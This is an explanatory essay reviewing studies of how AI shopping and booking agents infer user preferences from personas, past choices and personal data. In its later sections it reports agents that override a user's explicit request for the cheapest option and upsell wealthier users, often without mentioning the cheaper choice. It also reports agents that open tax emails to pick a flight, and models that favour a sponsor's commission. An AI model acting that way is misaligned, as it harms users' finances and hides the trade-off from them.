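To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask the model what share of students would take the cheaper room, then have it book rooms for a hundred students. If it estimates 60% but books the cheaper room every time, a wrong belief about students is probably not the cause.

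### Comparing the instructions with the choices

To test obedience, researchers have to know exactly what the prompt asks for. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 personas, 23 of which had a known set of intended weights. They tested three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in games where two players share a resource or contribute to a common fund. Each move affects the model's earnings, its partner's earnings and the environment. Apart from a constant, the utility is

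utility = money × [(1 − altruism) × own earnings + altruism × partner's earnings] − equality × (gap in earnings) + environment × (environmental benefit)

The weights on money, equality and environment add up to 1, ignoring signs. (A negative equality weight means that the persona likes inequality.)

Players' choices reveal these weights, much as hotel bookings reveal willingness to pay. In an invented example without a partner, one move earns 10 tokens and another earns 6 tokens plus 5 units of environmental benefit. A player who weights money and the environment equally scores the moves 5.0 and 5.5 and picks the greener one. A player who puts two thirds of the weight on money and one third on the environment scores them 6.7 and 5.7 and takes the money. Abels and colleagues fitted the weights to hundreds of game scenarios. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random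 errors, so that they would be less likely to mistake an error for a preference.

The prompts described the priorities in words, as a user might. The inferred weights followed the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. The match was closest for extreme priorities. For personas meant to care only about reducing inequality, the average inferred weight on that goal was 0.98, against a target of 1.

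Personas with moderate priorities differed less from one another. Those meant to give money a weight of one third gave it 0.47 on average, and those meant to give it one half gave it 0.48. The weights also depended on the game. A persona meant to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.88 in another, but only 0.42 in a game about a shared resource that could run out.

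These games are very different from a hotel website, and each persona had only one wording. Words such as "equally important" also leave more room for interpretation than a number. But the departures were at least partly systematic, because the inferred weights predicted new choices better than the intended ones did. Ana could probably get an agent to choose by price alone, but it might not distinguish between "the price matters a little more than the view" and "they matter equally".

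The results also count against the idea that models exaggerate every priority. An intended weight of one half on money didn't turn into 1.

### Does a description change the model's internal evaluation?

A model might produce choices that suit a persona without changing how it represents the options internally. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to test this. They offered the models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and calculated a utility for each task from the models' choices. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates this utility from the numbers the network computes while it processes the task. On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

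The probe's estimates changed with the persona. In Gemma, the probe rated harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones by default, but 1.2 points above them when the prompt gave the model an evil persona. A prompt such as "you adore cheese" raised the probe's ratings of tasks about cheese, closely matching the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues also changed the internal numbers directly. By pushing them in the probe's direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other, they could move Gemma's chance of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%. The pattern the probe found can control the choice, at least in this model. The same intervention could make the model choose a task that went against its persona, which counts against the explanation that the pattern represents compliance with the prompt instead of a preference.

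This suggests that a description can affect how a model chooses, not only how it explains the choice. It doesn't show that the new preferences resemble a real person's. The models were also playing the persona and choosing tasks for themselves, whereas a shopping assistant would be told "the user adores cheese" instead of "you adore cheese". It would be useful to know whether both sentences change the same internal pattern.

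### Who writes the description?

Few users will write a page about themselves, so an assistant may have to fill in the details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers took combinations of age, sex, race and US state from census data, then had six open models add more and more detail, from occupations to political views and life stories. They used the personas to simulate US presidential elections.

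With Llama 3.1 70B, personas containing only census facts came closest to the actual 2024 US election result. The more of each persona the model wrote, the more the simulated vote moved towards the Democrats, until they won every state. The more detailed personas also tended to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, although there were no human answers to compare this with. These were simulated populations, but an assistant could make the same mistake with one user. If it expands "Ana, 34, works in a museum" into a paragraph about her commitment to sustainable travel, it may book a more expensive hotel to satisfy a preference it made up.

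Descriptions based on evidence do better. In *PAARS*, Mansour and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.0, now an old model, read the histories of real shoppers and write a profile of each one, including attitudes to price, brands and reviews. The model then had to pick which of four products the shopper had bought. Without any information about the shopper, it was right 25.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Its accuracy rose to 41.1% with the shopping history and to 47.3% with both the history and the profile.

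That still means choosing wrongly more than half the time. The test was also fairly easy, because the three other products came from outside the shopper's known interests, whereas Ana's assistant has to choose between hotel rooms she might plausibly book.

Describing the user can bring the model's guess closer to what that person chose but still miss details. In one example, the model had to guess the search that led a shopper to a knee brace. Without a profile it suggested "knee brace for pain relief", and with one it suggested "knee brace for women". The shopper had typed "adjustable knee brace for women".

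The profiles also made the simulated shoppers more realistic as a group, more than halving the measured distance between the agents' pattern of clicks across search result positions and the human pattern. But in replays of three real experiments on the shop's website, the agents got the direction of the change in sales right in two and overstated its size by a factor of 10 to 30.

Even these profiles involve some guesswork, because the prompt told the model to make its best guess when it was uncertain. In an illustrative example from the paper, a shopper who buys a guide to solo travel is labeled "single". A buyer who has a partner but likes to hike alone would get the same label, and an assistant that relied on it might never suggest a room for two.

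## Do past choices tell a model more than written instructions?

An assistant can use Ana's preferences without inventing labels such as "single" for her. She could state her preferences in a few sentences, or the assistant could put her earlier choices in the prompt unedited. Economists have compared these two kinds of input for an agent, which they call stated and revealed preferences, mainly with lotteries, because lotteries have few features and can be described exactly. Most pairs of lotteries, like the casino bets, have no correct answer.

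### Thirteen lotteries and two agents

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) analysed the choices of 267 adults in the United States. In the first part, each participant made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. In one of the harder pairs, one lottery paid $10.00, $5.25, $4.20 or $0.30 and the other paid $6.75, $5.85, $3.00 or $2.70, with the amounts equally likely within each lottery. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look at their earlier choices as they did so.

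In the second part, participants chose for themselves from 13 new pairs of lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare the agents' choices with theirs. They had good reason to take both parts seriously, because each participant played one lottery for real money, and either the participant or an agent might have chosen it.

The researchers built two agents on Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the participant's 13 earlier choices, including the lottery rejected each time. The other saw only the written instructions. The table also includes three comparisons:

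| What the prediction was based on | Match rate in the 13 new pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard model of risk-taking fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Past choices did better than written instructions by three percentage points, or less than half a lottery pair per person. An agent that knew nothing about the participant already matched 65% of choices, so the instructions added only six points and past choices added nine. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions.

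Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The model in the last row uses the logit formula, without a language model, to estimate two numbers for each participant: how much they dislike risk and how consistently they choose. It did about as well as Claude, so Claude had no advantage in learning from choices this simple. Claude's advantage is that it can also read what the participant wrote.

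### Why the written instructions fell short

Either the participants wrote poor instructions or Claude made poor use of good ones. To find out which, the researchers had Claude write instructions from each participant's 13 choices, with the same information and guidance that the participants had received. An agent that saw only this text matched 73% of the new choices, almost as many as the agent with the choices themselves. Text can therefore convey most of what the choices reveal. The more closely a participant's own instructions resembled Claude's, the smaller the gap between the two agents became. (Claude may also write in a way that suits Claude, so a human reader might not find its version clearer.)

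An earlier version of the study, with 147 participants, supports the same explanation. Predictions based on the instructions matched only 69% of the first 13 choices. Participants could see those choices on screen as they wrote the instructions, so the instructions can't have failed only because the later lotteries were different or because people changed their minds.

In that version, the instructions also did significantly worse than past choices on the easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better. In one such pair, the first lottery offered a 50% chance of $15.00 and otherwise $11.50, and the second offered a 25% chance of $15.50 and otherwise $2.50. Suppose a participant had written "go for the biggest prize", thinking of the harder pairs. An agent that took this literally would choose the second lottery, which pays $5.75 on average, compared with $13.25 for the first. Hardly anyone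 would choose that lottery themselves or think to write down the exception.

### Some people write much better instructions than others

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied differences in how well people instruct agents. Participants wrote instructions, once as buyer and once as seller, for an agent that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the two agents were bargaining over $4,000. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

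Everyone had the same goal, since a larger share of the $4,000 meant a larger bonus, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents couldn't see them. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency", and found that using better models made little difference.

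The car experiment shows that two users with identical aims can get very different results from the same model. However, a participant may have done badly because they were a poor negotiator, not because they explained their aim badly. A subjective choice requires no strategy, but the user has to know their own taste and put it into words, and the experiment doesn't show how much people differ in their ability at this.

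### Who is better off sending what?

In the lottery study, past choices gave a higher match rate for about half of the participants, and written instructions gave a higher one for about a quarter. The two did equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two they wanted their agent to use, and participants did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

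Thirteen test pairs give little information about any one person, so they are weak evidence that people divide into "showers" and "tellers" without knowing which they are. Claude's two agents made the same prediction in three quarters of cases, so only about three pairs decided which agent did better for a typical participant. The agent using past choices led by three percentage points overall, which means it was right in about 56% of the disagreements.

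If this small advantage were the same for everyone, and each pair had a one-in-four chance of producing a disagreement, chance alone would make past choices look better for about 47% of people and instructions for about 31%, with the remaining 22% tied. Ellis and Huang found a very similar split. Many people may therefore have seemed better served by their instructions only because of unpredictable luck in one or two pairs.

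The averages are better evidence that people misjudge the agents, because they depend less on luck. In the earlier version of the study, participants who sent their instructions expected them to do about 7 points better than their past choices, but the past choices did about 4 points better.

There is also some evidence that people really differ. Six of the 13 pairs in each part tested for an inconsistency first described by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone might prefer $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4, and then have to choose between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the standard theory of expected utility implies that they should choose the $3 again, but many people switch to the $4.

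In the earlier version, about a quarter of participants showed no inconsistencies of this kind, and the two agents did about equally well for them. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a 4.4-point drop in the match rate for written instructions but only a 2.2-point drop for past choices. Wavering alone doesn't easily explain why the gap grew, because it would pull both agents towards 50% and narrow the gap. It seems more likely that the inconsistent participants followed patterns they couldn't describe.

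### When the instructions and the choices conflict

In the earlier version, adding the participant's written instructions to the 13 choices made the predictions worse. An agent given both matched 72% of new choices, while an agent given only the choices matched 75% in the same sample.

When the written instructions and past choices agreed, the agent almost always followed them. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, even though the past choices were more often right. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions only 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference comes from how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but two models are too few to test the idea.

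Whether Claude's tendency to favor written instructions over past choices is a fault depends on the test. It lowers the match rate, but an agent that lets old choices override a written instruction fails the stated-aim test. If Ana writes "keep it cheap" after five expensive bookings, Claude would probably be more inclined than GPT-5.4 to book the cheaper room. The lottery participants had no reason to break with their past choices, so the experiment couldn't show which model handles a real change of mind better.

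### How good is 74%?

People don't always choose consistently, so the highest achievable match rate is below 100%. A score of 74% would be excellent if the highest achievable rate were 80%, but mediocre if it were 95%.

The lottery study can't show the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting people's choices. No pair appeared in both parts, so we can't work out how often people repeat their own choices.

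The first part of Ellis and Huang's study uses five pairs of lotteries from an experiment that did repeat questions. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants the same questions three times, with other questions in between, and 90% changed their answer to at least one. When the three repetitions came in a row and participants knew it, 71% still did. The switching happened almost entirely in "hard" pairs, where neither lottery was clearly better. Of the five pairs Ellis and Huang use, four are hard and one is easy.

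These figures count people who ever switched, not how often they switched, so they don't give the ceiling directly. But they suggest that it is well below 100%. Each part of the lottery study had five hard pairs. If participants were completely undecided on those and perfectly consistent on the other eight, the best possible match rate would be

(8 × 100% + 5 × 50%) / 13 ≈ 81%

Compared with having no information, past choices would then have raised accuracy by 9 points out of a possible 16. If participants were undecided on only two pairs, the highest possible accuracy would be 92%, and the same 74% would be a gain of 9 points out of a possible 27.

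The risk model provides another rough estimate of the ceiling. In its fit, the median participant would choose one of the two lotteries with a probability above 75% in eight of the 13 pairs. The best possible match rate is therefore between 75% and 100% in each of those pairs and between 50% and 75% in each of the other five, which puts the overall ceiling between 65% and 90%. Even this range may be wrong, because the model counts any pattern it can't represent, such as the Allais inconsistencies, as wavering.

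Repeating some of the questions would narrow the range, because the share of answers that stay the same is a lower limit on the ceiling. Someone who picks lottery A 80% of the time gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but an agent that always picks A matches them 80% of the time.

Most participants who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk. In some questions, Agranov and Ortoleva let participants pay a small fee to have a coin flip decide, and 29% did so at least once. Deliberate switching reflects neither indecision nor a gap in the analyst's data. Ana may likewise want a different restaurant each evening of her holiday. An agent that always books her favourite would get the highest match rate on any single evening, but she would probably be unhappy with the week as a whole.

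### Learning from users who never waver

Simulated users avoid the ceiling problem because researchers can make them perfectly consistent. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) invented users with known preferences, showed a model their choices, and compared its recommendations with what each user would have chosen. The latest results are for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which now have successors.

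Each simulated user splits $100 between two assets with different prices. A coin flip decides which asset pays out. The user's utility is

utility = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1 / (2 + β)

The function u determines *risk aversion* through the parameter ρ. The higher ρ is, the less utility each additional dollar adds. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the first 25 dollars add as much utility as the next 75. The parameter β is *disappointment aversion*, the extra weight a user puts on the worse outcome. When β is 0, both outcomes count equally. When it is 0.5, the better outcome gets a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. A negative β means the user gives more weight to the better outcome.

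Both kinds of aversion make a user cautious, but they produce different choices. A user who is only risk-averse buys more of the cheaper asset as soon as the prices differ. A user with a β of 0.1 buys equal amounts of both until one costs over 10% more than the other.

The researchers gave the models between 1 and 125 past choices and asked for recommendations at 25 new pairs of prices. For a user with preferences close to those of the median person in an earlier experiment, five choices brought GPT-5's recommendations to within 5% of the right amounts on average. Another 120 choices did not improve them.

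For some other users, GPT-5 never learned the preference. One such user had a β of 0.1 and a low risk aversion of 0.2. When one asset costs twice as much as the other, this user should buy about 20 units of the cheaper asset for every unit of the more expensive one. Even after 125 examples, GPT-5 still recommended roughly equal amounts at almost any price. In general, it learned strong risk aversion fairly well but largely missed disappointment aversion.

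With extra examples, Gemini 2.5's recommendations improved mainly for users with strong disappointment aversion and often got worse for other users. Claude Opus 4.1 improved for most kinds of user and learned both kinds of aversion.

Kim and colleagues also tried three standard machine-learning methods on the same data. All three kept improving as they received more choices, for nearly every kind of user. The information was in the data, so GPT-5's failure can't be due to a lack of evidence. (The comparison is about improvement between 5 and 125 choices, which also favours a method that starts out badly.)

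With only one example, GPT-5 made a more basic mistake. The simulated user had put nearly everything into asset A, which was much cheaper at the time. GPT-5 then recommended A at a wide range of prices, even when A was the more expensive asset. It copied the user's choice without accounting for the price difference behind it. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do the same in the hotel study, where it kept choosing the expensive room after three examples of a user doing so.

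### From lotteries to hotel rooms

These findings may apply less well to travel and shopping. The lottery study favoured past choices in one respect, because the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Two were earlier pairs with all the prizes multiplied by ten, and several others had only slightly different numbers. Travel choices can differ more from earlier ones, since Ana's next trip might be a honeymoon after five business trips.

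Hotel rooms also have more features than lotteries. Two numbers were enough to predict lottery choices about as well as Claude did, but the rooms in the Hong Kong survey varied in seven attributes, and real rooms vary in many more. Thirteen choices reveal little about how much a person values each one. And if all of Ana's past hotels had lifts, even a long list of bookings can't show how much she values a lift.

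The agent in the lottery study also saw what each participant had turned down, but a booking history often lists only what the user bought. Suppose that on Ana's last trip, harbour rooms cost 250 euros and street rooms cost 160. With the weights from the earlier example, she would take the street room 69% of the time, although she values the view at 80 euros. If the agent sees only that she booked a street room, it may conclude that she doesn't care about harbour views, whereas the prices would let it learn that the view wasn't worth an extra 90 euros to her. If the harbour rooms had been sold out, it would learn nothing about her taste from the booking.

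Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiPersona* that records of preferences mix a person's lasting traits with the circumstances of each occasion. They trained a system to separate the two and report that this helped most when the new occasion differed from the old ones. But their method concerns preferences between chatbot replies, which don't involve price or availability.

The clearest shopping evidence so far comes from the Amazon study by Mansour and colleagues, in which both purchase histories and the profiles based on them improved the model's guesses. So past purchases carry information about taste. But the shoppers didn't write the profiles, so the study can't show whether their own descriptions would have improved the guesses more than their histories did.

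Written instructions might well do better for hotels than they did for lotteries. Most people have no everyday words for how they feel about a 20% chance of $4, but they can easily write "a quiet room with a bath". They can also mention things that no past choice would reveal, such as a new baby or a broken leg. A traveller usually writes a request for one trip, whereas the lottery participants had to describe a general rule for choices they hadn't seen.

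A few words can also correct a misleading history. If Ana's employer paid for her last five hotels, the bookings will make her look indifferent to price, and more such bookings would make the agent more confident in that mistake. She could correct it by writing "I'm paying for this one myself", as long as the agent gives that sentence more weight than the five bookings.

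## Does access to personal data bring the choice closer to what the user asked for?

Ana may never think to tell the agent that she is paying for the room herself. If she has connected her email and accounts, the agent can look up what she earns and may take that as evidence of what she wants to spend. Some personal data help, such as a calendar that shows when she has to be in Chicago. Her tax return is a harder case, because it shows what she can afford, which may be much more than she wants to pay.

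In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 tests to find out what agents do with personal data. They gave agents the same requests from richer and poorer users and compared the prices of what the agents recommended.

### Thirty-two people called Alex

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, from five attributes with two values each: finances (high net worth or living paycheck to paycheck), job (executive or hourly worker), health (with or without a chronic condition), life events (stable or recently disrupted) and neighbourhood (high or low income). Every combination occurs once, so half of the wealthy users are hourly workers and half of the poorer ones are executives. This isolates the effect of finances but makes the users unlike real people.

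The agents searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), 200 health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science (from a net gain of $20,000 a year to a net cost of $61,000). Prices were the same for everyone. Each user made four kinds of request, which for flights were any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable and one under $200.

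In some tests the agent had no information about the user. In others, the prompt included the user's whole profile, or the agent could fetch the attributes with a tool or open the user's emails. The tool was optional, but GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models used it to fetch the user's finances every time.

Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers took their average price. They then calculated

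gap = average price for the 16 wealthy users − average price for the 16 poorer users

where "wealthy" refers only to the finances attribute. These are the gaps when the agent could fetch the full profile, averaged over the four kinds of request:

| Model | Flights ($) | Insurance ($ per month) | Doctoral programmes ($ per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 176 | 151 | 2,406 |
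| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 141 | 158 | 2,322 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 122 | 763 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 1,061 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74 | 124 | 2,647 |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | 56 | 1,622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 112 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 141 | 133 | 3,827 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 138 | 195 | 2,872 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 14 | 17 | −2,056 |

A dash means most of the model's answers failed a validity check, because the Gemini models sometimes made up catalogue numbers. Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. The study doesn't cover the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

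The smallest Qwen model looked up the finances in only 30% of tests, which probably explains its small gaps for flights and insurance. GPT-5 nano looked them up in 87% of tests and still had a gap of only $13 for flights. Priyanshu and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent can read such data without acting on it. But GPT-5 nano had a larger gap than GPT-5 for doctoral programmes, so the evidence for their view comes mainly from the flight results.

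Switching to another company's assistant might not help the user much. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models gave the more expensive recommendations to largely the same people among the 32 users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95.

### The profile mostly pushes prices up

An agent with access to personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones than an agent without it. Its insurance recommendations averaged $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer ones. When users asked simply for a flight or a plan, access to personal information moved the recommendations for wealthy users up 35.9 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking. Recommendations for poorer users moved down 2.4 points, which may not be a real change.

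Part of this asymmetry may come from the agents' defaults. The shopping agents in ACES favoured low prices when they knew nothing about the user. An agent that already recommends cheap flights has little room to go lower, so a poorer user gets roughly the same recommendations as someone with no profile, but the agent has a reason to spend more when a profile shows that the user is wealthy.

That may not be wrong. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that if Ana writes only "find me a flight", she may want a better seat, and that people with more money often pay for comfort. Only the match test could settle the question, but it requires the choices of real people, and all the users here are fictional. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects one kind of missing evidence by asking users which of several replies makes the best use of what an assistant has stored about them.

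The case for spending more also varies between products. The agents tended to recommend insurance plans with lower deductibles (the amount patients pay before the insurer starts to pay) to wealthier users. A human adviser might well do the opposite, because someone with large savings can absorb a high deductible more easily than someone with none. For doctoral programmes, the agents steered poorer users towards fully funded places and wealthier users with the same academic background towards higher-ranked departments, which may disadvantage the poorer users.

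### "Find the cheapest"

Such arguments don't apply to a request for the cheapest flight. An agent that followed the request would list the same five flights for everyone, so any systematic difference between users means it has failed the stated-aim test. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, says in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that being able to afford more shouldn't change the goal.

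Gemini 2.5 Flash failed badly, recommending flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, a gap of $208. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also failed, but by much less, with gaps of $21 and $20. Each list had five flights, so a single flight costing $100 more would produce a $20 gap.

Priyanshu and colleagues give this breakdown for only those three models, and they claim more than their figures support. They conclude that agents override the user's preferences in most cases, and they say that people who ask for the cheapest option receive one that costs $208 more. That figure comes from one model and compares two groups of users, not the recommended flight with the cheapest one. It also averages over five flights, so a list could start with the $91 fare and still average $336 if the other four flights cost about $397 each. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some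 agents let a profile outweigh an explicit request and that one widely used model did so by a lot.

Opus 4.8's gap of $198 in the large table, the largest flight gap in the study, is an average over four requests. The breakdown puts its gap at $20 for the cheapest flight and close to zero with a price limit. If the breakdown comes from the same tests as the table, the other two requests must have averaged about $385, and most of the $198 gap would come from requests that didn't ask for a low price.

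One of those two requests, for the most comfortable flight, raised the prices of recommended flights for both groups, but poorer users still got cheaper recommendations than wealthy ones. The researchers treat this as more evidence that rich users are steered towards expensive options. It also looks like a failure to do what the poorer users asked, since they too wanted comfort and had said nothing about saving money.

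Users would have trouble noticing this. When a wealthy user asked for the cheapest flight, the models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against something else. In most cases they recommended the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one existed.

### Why a number works better than a word

When the user asked for a flight under $200, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again an exception. Part of the reason is that the cheapest flight cost $91, so the gap couldn't exceed $109 for any agent that respected the limit. But an agent could still have recommended $190 flights to wealthy users and $95 flights to poorer ones, which most of the capable models did not do.

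Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a user profile may read "cheapest" as "cheapest among the flights that suit someone like this". A number is harder to reinterpret. That reading of "cheapest" would explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices when asked for the cheapest flight, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 mostly took the word literally.

Models also have trouble more generally with ignoring what they know about a user. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether to ignore the preference, mention it alongside other options, or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and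 the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The prompt had explicitly told the models to judge whether the preference applied.

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models do worse at this. Their figures fit that claim only without Qwen, the smallest model, which had the lowest score. All four models are now old.

Their proposed remedy has the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference to count. In symbols,

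P(intention | request, profile) ∝ P(request | intention, profile) × P(intention | profile)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's tax return makes the agent 70% sure that she wants comfort and leaves 30% for the lowest fare. Someone who wants comfort would type "find the cheapest flight" perhaps 2% of the time, and someone who wants the lowest fare 60% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for comfort and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the lowest fare. The probability that she wants comfort is now 0.014 / 0.194, or about 7%.

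If she had typed "find me a flight", which fits both intentions about equally well, the estimate would have stayed near 70%. So the same profile can reasonably affect how a model interprets a vague request and have almost no effect on how it interprets a clear one. Feng and colleagues report that their method made the models about 35% better at recognizing what users wanted, but they tested it on everyday preferences, not on wealth.

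### Ten emails are enough

Many users will never fill in a financial profile, so Priyanshu and colleagues also tested agents that had only an inbox. It held ten emails, two for each attribute. Richer and poorer users received emails with the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a wealthy user's email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains and a poorer user's an income of $31,400. These are the gaps for flights, in dollars:

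| Model | Subject lines only | Two emails | Four emails | All ten emails | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | 248 | 122 | 59 | 198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1 | 175 | 129 | 91 | 177 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 149 | 76 | 41 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 68 | 53 | 23 | 107 |

It matters more that the agent opened a tax filing to find a flight than that it inferred the user's wealth from it. The filing states the user's income, so the inference takes little skill. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could read only two emails, it picked the two about finances in 97% of tests.

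The gap shrank as the agents read more. The researchers think that the other emails dilute the financial ones, and the way they built the users makes this likely. Half of the wealthy users had a recent disruption in their lives, and the sample email for this disruption offers help with avoiding eviction, which few people with $847,000 in capital gains would receive. In a real inbox, messages about someone's job, neighbourhood and second home would mostly be consistent with the tax filing. Reading more might then strengthen the agent's impression of wealth, so the smaller gap for the full inbox is weak evidence that the gap would shrink for real users.

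### What happens when one attribute is hidden

An obvious remedy is to block sensitive data. In another set of tests, the profile tool refused to return one of the five attributes. The resulting gaps for insurance, in dollars per month, were:

| Hidden attribute | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 284 | 217 | 191 | 122 |
| Finances | −9 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
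| Job | 317 | 246 | 210 | 171 |
| Health | 323 | 219 | 220 | 126 |
| Life events | 287 | 232 | 201 | 124 |
| Neighbourhood | 317 | 236 | 210 | 131 |

Hiding the job increased GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, from $122 to $171. The paper's main text also gives $151 for hiding either the job or the neighbourhood. That figure doesn't appear in the detailed results for GPT-5.5, but it is the average of $171 and $131, so it may combine the two.

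Hiding the job also widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models. Priyanshu and colleagues attribute this to the agents putting more weight on the remaining financial information. That seems plausible, since a high net worth and an hourly job are mixed evidence about a user's budget, and hiding the job removes the part that suggests a tight one.

The design guarantees the tiny gaps in the second row, so they are not evidence for privacy controls. The gap compares wealthy users with poorer ones, and the two groups differ only in their finances. When the agent can't see the finances, it can't tell the groups apart.

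In real life, a job title or postcode reveals a lot about a person's wealth, so an agent could still steer a user whose finances are hidden. To measure this, researchers could hide users' finances and compare the prices recommended to executives with those recommended to hourly workers, or build users whose attributes are correlated as they are in the population.

Sellers may also draw conclusions from what Ana shares with her agent. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue that sellers could work out how much a customer is willing to pay from the description the customer gives an agent.

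### When the company earns a commission

In the tests described so far, more expensive flights usually offered something in return, such as a better cabin or no stops. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed most of that justification in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The system prompt stated that the company earned a commission on the sponsored airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, without requiring it. Details in the request, such as the user's occupation, suggested whether the user was well off.

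On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. Well-off users' desire for more comfort hardly explains this difference, since the flights differed mainly in price. The models seem to have favored the company's profit over users' interests more often when the users could afford the extra cost.

The differences between models were large. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 62 percentage points higher for well-off users, while Claude Opus 4.5's was only 2 points higher. (For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper reports a difference of 47 points in one place and 57 in another.) Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.8, had the largest flight gap in the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, where more money bought a better flight. Its gap was small when users asked for the cheapest flight. Perhaps these Claude models treat wealth mainly as a clue to taste, and not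 as permission to charge the user more. This is only a guess, because nobody has run both tests on the same version.

### One request at a time

Priyanshu and colleagues list several limits of their study. Each test was a single request, so a user couldn't reply "no, I meant the cheapest". They compared only two levels of wealth, far apart, so the effect may be smaller among most real users, whose wealth differs less. They always used a neutral system prompt and didn't test telling the agents to ignore the user's finances. OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News' *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

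A conversation wouldn't necessarily bring the agent back to the user's aim. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users and studied how the descriptions changed the models' written replies. When the user asked for personal advice, a description made eight of the models more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, descriptions made most models more open to the user's position when the user disagreed with them. Age, job and similar facts were enough to produce this effect in the one model the researchers checked.

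Kelley and Riedl also had that model, Qwen3 235B, defend a user's long-term goal over ten rounds while a second copy played the user and argued for an immediate wish. Adding a description of the user made no clear difference. But the model gave up the goal significantly more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience than when the arguments were general.

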